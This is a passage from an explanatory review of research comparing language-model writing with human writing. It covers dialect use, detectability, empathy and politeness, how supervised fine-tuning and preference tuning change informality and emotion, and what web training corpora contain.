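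Asking a model for non-standard language does not reliably make it use such language as often as people do, and can make it use some features more often. In the interviews that Dunlap and McCoy collected, people used "ain't" 85 times per 10,000 sentences. GPT-4o-mini used it less than once, Llama 159 times and Gemma 254 times. In the tweets, Llama used it more than three times as often as people did. All three models underused negative concord, as in "I don't never have no problems", in the interviews. These are regular features of a dialect with its own grammar, not simply marks of casual speech. Still, the results suggest that models sometimes add such features as well as remove them. A model told to write in a dialect may overuse its best-known word and underuse the rest of its grammar.

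### Base models and calibration

The study of social media replies also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Replies from the base versions were harder to tell from those written by people. Pagan and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces regularities that make text more machine-like. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was no harder to tell from people than the 8-billion-parameter one.

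The comparison covers only two pairs of models, and a reply that is hard to detect can still differ from human replies. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fooled the classifier more often than most models did, but it was also among the models that differed from people in the most Empath categories. The comparison is stronger evidence that tuning affects overall style than that it affects any particular kind of emotional or social word.

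Pagan and colleagues next tried to make the replies more human by adding help one step at a time:

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2–6 points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Fell by a further 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | Mixed; helped tuned models more than base ones |
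| Choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies | Usually fell by a further 5–10 points |

The examples worked better than the description, perhaps because ten real replies show what the sarcasm looks like and a phrase such as "sarcastic and direct" doesn't. After calibration, the classifier was still right about 70–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Calibration also changed which features best distinguished model text from human text. Hashtags and emoji became less important, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity gained relative importance on X and Reddit, but this can happen without the gap in toxicity growing if other features become less useful. These changes suggest that surface conventions are easier to copy than vocabulary and hostility.

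The settings that best fooled the classifier also made the replies less similar in content to the ones real users had written. On Reddit, typical similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers instead picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, similarity rose to 0.36, but the replies were often no harder to detect. The two methods picked the same candidate only 5–10% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance.

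Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and matching what humans mean. Their measure may overstate the loss of meaning, because a user could have answered the same post in many ways, and a reply that differs from the user's actual one isn't necessarily a worse imitation. A comparison with second replies by the same people would show how much similarity to expect.

### More social words, or fewer?

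Two of the comparisons found opposite results for social language. Sandler and colleagues found more social words in ChatGPT-3.5's conversations than in people's, whereas Bian and colleagues found fewer in newer models' conversations.

| | Sandler and colleagues | Bian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT-3.5 | Eight models, including o3 and Llama 4 |
| Models' task | Talk about an emotional experience | Discuss a topic in a chatroom |
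| Human baseline | Crowd workers given the same task | Crowd workers playing a profile or discussing articles |
| LIWC category | Social behaviour | Social processes |
| Social words in model text | More (4.42% against 2.76%) | Fewer |

In the dialogues Sandler and colleagues used, one speaker describes a situation linked to an emotion, such as anger at a classmate who was cruel to the speaker's daughter, and the other responds. People and chatbots worked from the same situations, so a difference in subject cannot easily explain the result. Length might contribute, because the chatbots' dialogues were much longer, which left more room for thanks and offers of help after the speaker had told the story.

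The human baseline is a more serious problem for the opposite finding. The crowd workers in PersonaChat played characters who were getting to know each other, with profiles that included lines such as "I love to cook for my family and friends". The models mostly debated public questions and were told not to introduce themselves or restate their roles. The people therefore had more reason than the models to mention mothers, boyfriends and friends. The models also used words like "think" and "because" more often, as one would expect in a debate.

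The two studies did not count quite the same thing either. "Social behaviour" in the 2022 version of LIWC covers caring and helping, politeness, conflict, moral judgment and communication. Words for caring and helping rose from 0.72% of the text in human dialogues to 1.75% in ChatGPT's, which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total increase. Polite words rose from 0.22% to 0.49%, while words for conflict fell from 0.20% to 0.11%. Bian and colleagues cite the 2015 version, in which "social processes" also includes words for people, such as family and friends. A text can easily gain the first kind of word while losing the second. Suppose two people answer a worried friend:

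> My sister had the same thing last year, and our mum was a wreck.

> That sounds really hard. I'm here to help, and I can support you through this.

The first message mentions people, and the second has the vocabulary of caring. Which one is more "social" depends on the dictionary.

In *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu found the same split using a single version of the dictionary. They gave 24 people and 24 models the same verbal creativity exercises, such as inventing words and paraphrasing "childish". The models scored 1.8 times as high as the people on words for caring and helping, but less than half as high on references to people and about a tenth as high on family words. The people wrote phrases such as "mummy's baby", while the models tended to use words like "helpful" and "kindly".

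The study was small, the answers were very short, and the human writers were students who spoke English as a second language, so the exact ratios may not hold in conversation. But the study shows that the two results can both be true. It also fits the rewriting experiments, in which models removed first-person pronouns from stories and added expressions of empathy to workplace emails.

The dictionary is probably only part of the explanation. Sandler and colleagues also found that ChatGPT used "you" and "we" more often than people did. LIWC's older category counts those pronouns as social, so ChatGPT might have scored higher than people on that measure too. Scoring both sets of dialogues with both versions of the dictionary would be the simplest way to find out. The claim that models use more social language is too broad for the present evidence, which better supports the narrower claim that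 they use more words for caring and fewer for particular people.

### Displayed empathy

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support and collected replies from three models and from writers with a background in psychology. Independent raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. These differences are small to medium (Cohen's *d* of about 0.4).

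Length does not explain this preference. Human and GPT-4 Turbo replies both averaged 234 words, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 replies averaged 147 and 166. The shorter model replies still received higher ratings than the human ones.

To find out what the raters were responding to, the researchers checked each reply for ten tactics. At least 97% of each model's replies paraphrased what the person said, and at least 90% validated the person's feelings as reasonable. None of the models' replies used self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience). It appeared in 17% of the hired writers' replies and, in a second study, in 68% of the popular Reddit comments used as the human baseline.

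Writers who disclose something about their own lives in a reply may naturally mention a sister or a friend. A lack of self-disclosure would help explain how models can show more empathy than human writers while mentioning fewer people. A chatbot also has good reason to leave it out, since it would have to invent any sister it mentioned.

The models' tactics also came in a predictable order. A typical reply opens by restating the problem and validating the feeling, perhaps after an "I'm so sorry to hear that", then alternates between advice or information and further reassurance. The researchers' full template matched 83–90% of the models' replies in the first study, compared with 40% of the human ones. They had built the template from those same replies, so the second study is the better test. There it matched 60–83% of replies by three newer models and only 6% of the Reddit comments. The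 contrast with Reddit is partly due to who was writing, since volunteers on a forum often reply because they have been through the same thing, whereas the hired writers were replying as a job.

The raters judged single replies and were not the people who had asked for support. Someone who reads "it's understandable that you feel this way" in many replies may find it less comforting than the raters did.

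Models also add such acknowledgments when the task is to disagree. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models answer posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They used classifiers to look for nine social functions, including support, conflict and trust (a willingness to rely on the other person's judgment). Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often in phrases like the one in the title. Among the human comments that had changed the poster's mind, trust was the second rarest of the nine. About 23% of human comments had no identifiable social function, while every model reply had at least one. Crowd workers judged the models' arguments more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases, although they were guessing how someone else would react.

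In the study of Bangladesh, raters scored all seven models lower on empathy than people. This may not contradict the earlier results, because Prama and colleagues used a scale for judging personas, where empathy means how far the rater can identify with the character. Raters may find it hard to identify with a character who never mentions corruption, even if the answer is courteous.

### When hedges count as empathy

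*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that seems to favour people. The study used recorded meetings in which four participants design a remote control. At 199 moments, it compared what the project manager said next with what Llama 3.1 8B wrote when given the preceding conversation. The project managers scored higher than the model on a combined measure of empathy words and hedges (expressions that soften a claim, such as "maybe").

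Counting empathy words and hedges separately reverses the result for empathy. The project managers' turns contained 3 empathy words and 116 hedges, and Llama's contained 30 and 94. Llama's turns were longer (38.5 words on average compared with 23.5), so rates are fairer than counts. Per thousand words, the managers used about 0.6 empathy words and 25 hedges. Llama used about 3.9 and 12, which is around six times as many empathy words and half as many hedges. Khan and colleagues also describe the human advantage as one of hedging rather than empathy.

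Even the result for hedges needs some care. The researchers selected the managers' turns by searching for questions, phrases such as "how might" and, in longer turns, modal verbs. This method favours tentative sentences, and they did not select Llama's turns the same way. The managers used only three empathy words in 199 turns, which is too few to show much except that they rarely expressed empathy while designing a remote control.

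Hedging also belongs to politeness, where the findings point the other way. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, uses a distinction that is standard in linguistics. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example through compliments or expressions of interest. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the other person, for example through hedges and indirect requests. (The terms do not refer to positive and negative emotion.)

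In one experiment, models commented on someone's work by choosing "was" or "wasn't" and one of four adjectives. People who want to be both honest and kind about a bad poem often say that it "wasn't terrible". Large models mostly made the same choices as people. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had almost none. When people and models could write freely, evaluators preferred the models' responses, but the models relied too heavily on negative politeness, even where the occasion called for warmth.

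This could mislead the person receiving the feedback. Zhao gives the example "I am somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". A colleague who writes this usually means that something is wrong, but the same sentence may mean very little when it comes from a model that routinely hedges.

The findings on hedging from the meetings and the feedback experiments may be compatible, because people hedge for different reasons in the two settings. A project manager who says "maybe we could, I don't know, make it yellow" is thinking aloud, which Llama did not need to do because it wrote its suggestion in one go. Someone who tells a friend that a poem "might perhaps benefit from another draft" is trying not to hurt the friend's feelings. A count of hedges does not distinguish between these uses, so it cannot show by itself whether a model is more polite than a person or only less hesitant.

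## Where in training the change appears

The simplest way to isolate the effect of post-training is to give a base model and its tuned version the same task. Both have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so post-training is the main difference between them. A more detailed comparison also includes the versions saved after each stage of post-training. Few developers release all of these versions, so this comparison relies heavily on the OLMo and Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI, which are much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

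Comparing a base model with its tuned version is the most direct test of whether post-training changes a model's style. But researchers have to prompt the two differently, because a tuned model answers requests while a base model only continues text. This difference in prompts can itself change the style.

### Matching an informal request

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten lineages with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took 287 requests, including ones for advice, explanations and creative writing, and used fixed rules to change the wording but not the content. Each request appeared in Standard American English, an informal and a formal version of Standard English, and six other varieties: British, Australian, African American and Appalachian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian Pidgin. In one request, a sister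 "who keeps dragging me to the movies" becomes a sister "who keep dragging me" in the African American version. Every saved version of each model answered every request.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model adapts its reply to the way the user writes. They first removed everything the reply had copied from the request, so that a model could not score by repeating the user's words. They then calculated a density for each text, which is the number of times a feature occurs divided by the number of times it could have occurred. The convergence ratio compares the densities of the replies with those of the requests:

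convergence ratio = (density in replies to the informal version − density in replies to the standard version) / (density in the informal requests − density in the standard requests)

Suppose that contractions are the only informal feature. The informal requests contract 80% of the phrases that allow it ("I am", "do not"), and the standard ones contract 20%. A model contracts 35% of such phrases when it answers the informal requests and 29% when it answers the standard ones. The requests differ by 60 points and the replies by 6, so the ratio is 6/60, or 0.10. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 that they do not differ at all. (For features such as spelling, which have few opportunities to occur in a short reply, Kou and colleagues used rates per 100 words instead.)

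The ratio measures how much a model adapts its informality to the user, not how informal it is overall. A model that contracts 60% of phrases for everyone scores 0, as does one that contracts 5% for everyone. A fall in the ratio therefore shows that casual users no longer get more casual answers than other users, but it doesn't by itself show that answers have become more formal.

Preference tuning lowered the ratio for informal requests in all ten lineages. The table gives the values for seven of them.

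| Lineage | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.422 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| Tülu-3 8B | not tested | 0.080 | 0.027 |

In each of these lineages, preference tuning removed more than half of the matching left after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the falls are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but ten falls out of ten would be very unlikely by chance, even given that the OLMo-2 models share much of their training. The prompt format was the same before and after this step, so the format cannot explain the result. The final reinforcement learning changed little. In OLMo-2 7B, for example, the ratio went from 0.009 to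 0.007.

The absolute change is small, however. After supervised fine-tuning, these models reproduced only about 3–8% of the difference between informal and standard requests, so preference tuning could remove little more. If post-training causes a large loss of informality, most of that loss must happen between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, where the measurements are least reliable.

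### The base model's score depends on the prompt

Kou and colleagues give two very different ratios for informal requests to the base version of OLMo-2 7B, 0.413 in the main text and 0.023 in the table of all models. Both are correct, because they come from different ways of prompting the model. For the first, the researchers put the request into the chat template (the fixed format, with markers for each speaker, in which tuned models receive messages). For the second, they presented it as part of a transcript introduced as a conversation between a user and "a helpful assistant". They also prompted the base models a third way, by giving them the bare request to continue.

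The choice between the chat template and the transcript changes both the size of the fall and the stage of training where it appears. With the chat template, the ratio falls from 0.413 to 0.039 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.009 during preference tuning, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for over 90% of the fall. With the transcript, the ratio rises from 0.023 to 0.039 during supervised fine-tuning, then falls to 0.009 during preference tuning. The total fall is 0.014 instead of 0.404, about 29 times smaller.

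Neither prompt is clearly the right one. A base model has not learned to treat the chat template as a change of speaker, so it may continue in the user's voice. That would produce a high score without showing how the model would reply to someone. The transcript makes it clear that someone else is speaking, but it also describes that person as a helpful assistant. A model trained on a lot of customer service correspondence may write such a person's replies in standard English. In that case, the prompt would cause some of the change usually credited to post-training.

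Because of this problem, Kou and colleagues sensibly count a fall between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model only if it appears with all three prompts. For informal requests, it does so in three of the six lineages they tested with all three. There is good evidence that preference tuning makes models match informal language less. Supervised fine-tuning probably does too, at least in some models, but the size of its effect is not yet known.

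Base models also differ greatly from one another. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 0.408 for informal requests as a base model and 0.012 after tuning, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.025 and 0.020. The ratio fell from the base model to the final release in all 12 further model families, but it could not fall far in families whose base model hardly adapted to informal users. Some recent base models may have learned to write like an assistant from model-written text in their training data, the kind of contamination that led Milička and colleagues to value the older davinci-002.

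Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored at most 0.053, so the lack of adaptation is not limited to small open models. We cannot tell where it came from without the chatbots' base versions.

### Formal requests and the order of prestige

The models continued to match formal requests at every stage of training. After preference tuning, OLMo-2 7B still had a ratio of 0.141 for formal requests, about 16 times its ratio for informal ones. It tends to answer more formally when the user writes formally, but casual writing barely changes its answers. This asymmetry is better evidence of a shift toward formality than the low ratio for informal requests alone, because a model that had merely stopped adapting to the user's style would have ratios near zero for both.

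British spelling falls between the two. OLMo-2 7B had a ratio of 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference tuning. The prompt matters much less here, since the three ways of prompting the base model gave ratios between 0.136 and 0.174. Preference tuning made models match British spelling less in nine of the ten lineages. Post-training therefore reduces some kinds of matching unrelated to informality.

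After post-training, the models hardly matched African American English, with ratios near zero in every lineage. They could still write it. When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2 7B used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies.

Kou and colleagues also ranked the six varieties by social prestige, based on earlier studies of people's attitudes. British English came first, Australian English second, and the other four tied for last. The correlation between this ranking and how strongly OLMo-2 7B matched each variety was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after preference tuning. With four varieties tied, 0.845 is the highest possible correlation, and 0.778 is the value that results when British and Australian English swap places. The base model therefore already matched British and Australian English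 more strongly than any of the other four, and post-training changed only the order of those two.

Post-training thus reduced matching but did not create the order. The order may reflect how the researchers detected each variety rather than its prestige. They detected British and Australian English mainly by spelling, and the other varieties by grammar and vocabulary. A model can write "colour" without changing anything else in the sentence, whereas matching "who keep dragging me" requires a different grammar.

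### What a training step favours

When nearly all replies are in standard English, they may not show whether a model's preference against informal replies is strong or weak. Kou and colleagues therefore also measured how each training step changed the probability of replies they had prepared in advance.

For each request they took a standard reply and made a second version that differed only in matching the user's variety. They then asked how much more or less probable each version became during a training step:

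change = (log probability after the step − log probability before it) / number of tokens

The "matching bonus" is the difference between the change for the matched reply and the change for the standard reply when the user writes in the variety, minus the same difference when the user writes in standard English. Subtracting the second difference removes any general preference for or against the variety's features.

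For example, suppose that after a training step, the change for a user who writes informally is −0.05 for the informal reply and +0.01 for the standard reply, a difference of −0.06. For a user who writes standard English, the changes are −0.09 and +0.01, a difference of −0.10. The bonus is −0.06 − (−0.10), or +0.04. It is positive because the informal reply's probability fell less for the informal user, even though it fell for both users. A positive bonus therefore does not mean that informal replies became more common.

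For informal requests, the bonus during preference tuning was negative in six of the ten lineages. It was −0.028 in OLMo-3 7B and +0.012 in OLMo-2 32B, but OLMo-2 32B also matched informal users less after this step, as the table of convergence ratios shows. Its preference tuning raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, and a reply can become relatively more probable while still being too rare to appear in ordinary output. So the diagnostic is a poor guide to what a model will write, but it can show differences that don't appear in the output.

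In OLMo-2 1B and 7B, supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced bonuses of −0.032 and −0.037 for informal requests. Preference tuning produced −0.007 and −0.004, the second not clearly different from zero. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning moved the two models away from matching informal users several times as much as preference tuning did. The chat-template figures also suggest that supervised fine-tuning plays the larger role, though two small models from one developer are limited evidence.

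Kou and colleagues put more weight on a comparison between varieties of English. After adjusting for each reply's length and its probability before preference tuning, they found that tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lineages. The average gap was 0.020 per token, which over a 100-token reply would change the relative probability of two versions by a factor of about seven.

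The researchers added this adjusted analysis after registering their plans. The registered analysis gave results in the same direction in nine lineages, but only two of those results were clearly above zero. I think the unequal treatment of varieties is a plausible finding that needs another test. Adding training pairs that reward matching can reverse some of the loss, so the standard default is not a fixed property of these models.

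### Do tuned models use fewer conversational markers?

The claim about informality covers adaptation and, more basically, whether tuned models use fewer contractions, fillers and slang words than base models do. *Do LLMs write like humans?* gives the most detailed figures. Its researchers took texts from sources such as podcasts, blogs, news and film scripts, gave models roughly the first 500 words of each, and compared the models' continuations with the rest of the original. The table gives each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate, with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in that order. Discourse particles are words such as "well" and "anyway" at the start of a sentence. An omitted "that" is one left out of a sentence such as "I think he went".

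| Feature | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 142, 129 | 141, 139 | 60 |
| Discourse particles | 146, 140 | 89, 91 | 60 |
| Omitted "that" | 134, 151 | 75, 73 | 66 |
| Second-person pronouns | 118, 110 | 77, 81 | 52 |
| Emphatics ("really", "a lot") | 76, 75 | 97, 98 | 68 |
| Nominalizations | 88, 91 | 145, 151 | 214 |
| Present participial clauses | 94, 102 | 224, 261 | 527 |

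Most of the results fit the common complaint that tuning makes text less informal. Tuning made Llama's prose denser and less like speech, with many more nominalizations and more participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring". It also reduced discourse particles and direct address. But tuned Llama still used contractions about 40% more often than people did, almost the same rate as its base version. Tuning also raised its use of emphatics to about the human level.

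GPT-4o's low rate of contractions may come from OpenAI's tuning, or it may already have been present in the base model, which OpenAI has not released. Either way, post-training does not inevitably produce a low rate of contractions. Developers make different choices in post-training, so a change in one company's models may be absent or reversed in another's. Llama's tuned versions joined clauses with words such as "and" and "but" more often than people did (127–141% of the human rate), while GPT-4o did so less often (59%).

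The evidence that tuning matters is stronger for slang and swearing. The words that the tuned versions of Llama underused most, compared with people, include "ok", "yep", "blah" and several forms of "fuck", all at less than a fiftieth of the human rate. The words that the base versions underused most are largely names and rare words, although they also include "jeez" and "y'all". This suggests that most of the underuse of swearing and chatty words comes from post-training.

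Base models' average rates are closer to human rates than the tuned models' are, but their texts are nearly as easy to detect with a classifier that considers combinations of features. That classifier told model texts from human ones with about 93–94% accuracy for the base models and 95% for the tuned ones. A simpler classifier, which adds up the effects of individual features, reached about 75% for the base models and over 90% for the tuned ones. One reason base models' texts are still detectable may be that these models sometimes get stuck repeating a word. The smaller one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

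Milička and colleagues used a similar design, but with British texts and with Biber's dimensions instead of individual features. Of all the models they tested, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters came closest to human style. Its overall deviation was about as large as the ordinary difference between the two halves of a human text. davinci-002 did well on a dimension where almost every other model failed. This dimension separates explicit references from those such as "there" and "then", which depend on a situation the reader shares. Most tuned models made such references explicit.

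In both studies, post-training moves English prose away from human style and mostly toward the informational end. This fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that replies from base models are harder to detect. In all these studies, though, the base and tuned versions received different prompts. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, the base models received only the text, while the tuned ones were also told to continue in the same "style, tone, and diction". This instruction could have helped the tuned models, which would make the gap an underestimate, but it could also have put them into their role as assistants. Some of Llama's tuned output began by announcing the continuation, which no human author had done.

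Some of the difference between base and tuned models could come from their prompts rather than their training. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same texts to continue under two system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before the user's message. One was a short request to continue the text, and the other was the long prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Under the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short prompt, even though its training was the same in both cases.

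The same researchers could not properly repeat the comparison in Czech because none of the base models they tried could write Czech reliably. Finished models differed more from human style in Czech than in English, but it is unknown how much of that is due to post-training.

### Following a partner's style

People tend to pick up the wording and grammar of whoever they are talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) tested whether models do the same by having them replace one speaker in existing human dialogues. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, models strongly matched the style of the dialogue, but tuned models did so less than base models.

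Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the data from that experiment. The analysis covers eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, all responding at the same 1,901 points in everyday conversations. Eberstadt counted grammatical patterns (such as a noun phrase made up of an article and a noun) rather than style words, and checked whether each pattern in one turn reappeared in the next.

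When Eberstadt compared replies with the same amount of grammatical structure, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given pattern from its partner were about 40% lower than for a base model. Without that adjustment, the result looks like the opposite of the earlier one, because in all eight pairs the tuned model repeated more of its partner's patterns than the base model did. Tuned models share more grammar with their partners mainly because their replies contain more structure, which gives them more patterns in common with any sentence, and not because they follow their partners more closely. Their replies also overlapped more with sentences from unrelated conversations.

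The tuned models' replies were, however, closer in meaning to the preceding turn in all eight pairs. A tuned model seems to follow the content of the other person's turn more closely while matching its style less. This agrees with the fall in matching that Kou and colleagues observed. In this comparison, both versions of a model completed the same dialogues.

In real conversations, however, a tuned chatbot seems to follow its partner far more than a person would, at least by one measure. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied thousands of ChatGPT conversations and measured how much more likely each side was to use a type of word when the other side had just used it. For English function words, the increase averaged 6.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. For common nouns, it was 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for users. The figures for everyday dialogues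 between people were similar to those for ChatGPT's users.

The results are compatible because ChatGPT can echo a user's vocabulary without matching the user's informality. An answer to a question about a landlord's deposit will contain "landlord" and "deposit" whatever its register, and a model that restates the question will also reuse some of its function words. Kou and colleagues excluded copied phrases for this reason. When they applied earlier measures based on function words to the replies in their study, the scores hardly changed between training stages or between varieties of English. Blevins did not compare ChatGPT with a base model, so the study cannot show whether training strengthened or weakened the echo.

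### Emotion in stories

There is much less evidence on how positivity changes across training stages than on how register does. The most detailed results come from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue about 3,000 short stories from *The New Yorker* and some amateur stories. A classifier gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, and "warmth" covers admiration, approval, caring, gratitude, love and joy.

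| Family | Human | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

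Between the base model and the final post-trained one, conflict in the stories fell by more than four-fifths and warmth nearly quadrupled, but sadness and fear each rose about fivefold. Warmth never reached the human level. Among sentences labelled as conflict, fear, sadness or warmth, the share that were warm was 3% for the base model, 16% for the final model and 15% for the human stories. On this rough measure, the final model's stories are about as positive as the human ones. They differ mainly in having less anger and surprise and many more neutral sentences.

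The figures for the base model are also doubtful. Li and colleagues suggest that its text contains so much conflict because emotional genres are common on the web. Another possible reason is that its sentences are long, averaging about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the final model. A classifier that has to choose one label is less likely to label a 41-word sentence neutral than a short one. The researchers checked that sentence length could not explain the gap between the final model and people, but that check does not cover the change from the base model to the final one.

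The prompts also differed here. The base model received only the story so far, while the other versions received instructions to finish it in the same tone and style. Li and colleagues warn that the first step therefore reflects the prompt as well as the training.

Comparing the supervised fine-tuned version with the preference-tuned version avoids that problem because both received the same instructions. After preference tuning, surprise and curiosity fell by almost half, and neutral sentences increased from 35% to 43%. Warmth rose by 1.2 points and sadness by 2. In the cleanest comparison, then, preference tuning made stories calmer but did not clearly change the balance between pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

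Li and colleagues also compared the base and final versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 55–68% in the base versions to 33–39% in the final versions, a little below the human figure of 41%. The fall is therefore not limited to OLMo, although OLMo's, to 21%, was unusually steep.

People's amateur stories ranged from 23% to 41% on the same combined measure, depending on the source, but the final OLMo model's continuations all fell between about 17% and 21%. The model wrote with about the same level of emotion whatever it was continuing, so the gap between its writing and people's depended mostly on the human source. This resembles the rewriting experiments, where angry and enthusiastic texts both became milder.

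The vocabulary lists in *Do LLMs write like humans?* also show that tuning changed the larger Llama's emotional vocabulary, toward a particular literary mood as much as toward happiness. The tuned model used "horrible" at less than 1% of the human rate, but it also underused "fortunately" and used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. None of these words was among the base version's most overused or underused.

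### Social language is largely untested

None of these studies tracked how politeness or expressions of empathy changed across the stages of training. The row for warmth in the story experiment comes closest, but it is a poor measure of social language. In a test on 1,000 sentences, the classifier recognized only one of the 19 that should have been labeled "caring". A model can also write characters who are cruel to each other without using less considerate language toward its user.

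Tuning lowered Llama's use of second-person pronouns from slightly above the human rate to about 80% of it, and its use of first-person pronouns from around 130% of the human rate to 110%. A dictionary-based measure that counts pronouns as social words could therefore fall after tuning, even if the model had learned to offer sympathy and help whenever a user mentioned a problem. The texts measured here were continuations of articles, scripts and podcasts, so the model was not replying to a user.

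In an example from Kou and colleagues, the smallest OLMo-2 model answered the request about the sister and the theatre tickets at two stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, its reply began "I'm sorry to hear about your financial situation, but I'm here to help!" After preference tuning, it began by saying the situation "presents a delicate balance". The later reply dropped the expression of sympathy, which is the opposite of what one would expect if preference tuning were the source of the chatbot's warmth. A single pair of replies doesn't show what happens on average, but the models and requests are public, so researchers could count such openings at every stage and have people rate the replies for empathy.

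## What pretraining text and example answers contribute

The simplest explanation of a model's style is that the model imitates the text it was trained on. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, while supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of example answers. If either source is more formal, cheerful or considerate than the writing researchers use as a baseline, the model could pick up that style without anyone intending it.

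### What a web corpus contains

The Schneier on Security essay *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* argues that models learn from writing and scripted film and television dialogue but have very little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up the vast majority of speech. The essay does not measure training data, but two studies of web corpora support its point about speech.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large English web collection in which an automatic classifier had labelled each document's register. Wikis and other informational pages account for 695 billion tokens, news and blogs for 545 billion, discussion forums for 314 billion and speech for 32 billion. The nine main registers total about 2,850 billion tokens, so forums make up roughly 11% and speech roughly 1%. These shares are approximate because a document can have more than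 one label. The speech category consists of texts such as interviews and speeches, which are very different from casual conversation between friends.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a 200-billion-token corpus by format instead. Audio transcripts, a category that includes newspaper interviews, made up 2.5% of it. But personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9%, and comment sections made up 8.3%.

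These corpora therefore contain almost no everyday speech, but they do contain casual writing. Blogs and comments, where people use contractions, slang and swearing, together make up almost a third of the second corpus. The scarcity of speech could explain why a model writes unconvincing small talk, but it is a poor explanation for why a model avoids contractions such as "don't".

### What filters remove

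Developers usually filter the text they collect before training on it, and they often judge a filter by the benchmark scores of a model trained on the filtered text. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of registers and tested them on standard benchmarks, such as science exam questions and common-sense puzzles. The best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces. Adding forum discussions and then speech lowered the average score.

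This gives developers a reason to leave out the most conversational text, though it does not show that they do. The forums and speech may have done harm only because they replaced more useful text, since the total amount of training text was fixed. The benchmarks also did not test whether a model could hold a conversation.

Wettig and colleagues measured how two widely used filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext identifies pages that resemble a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows each format's percentage of the corpus.

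| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu halves the share of comment sections and quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles, as expected if filtering makes training text more formal. Filtering with DCLM-fasttext, however, increases the share of all three of the more informal formats.

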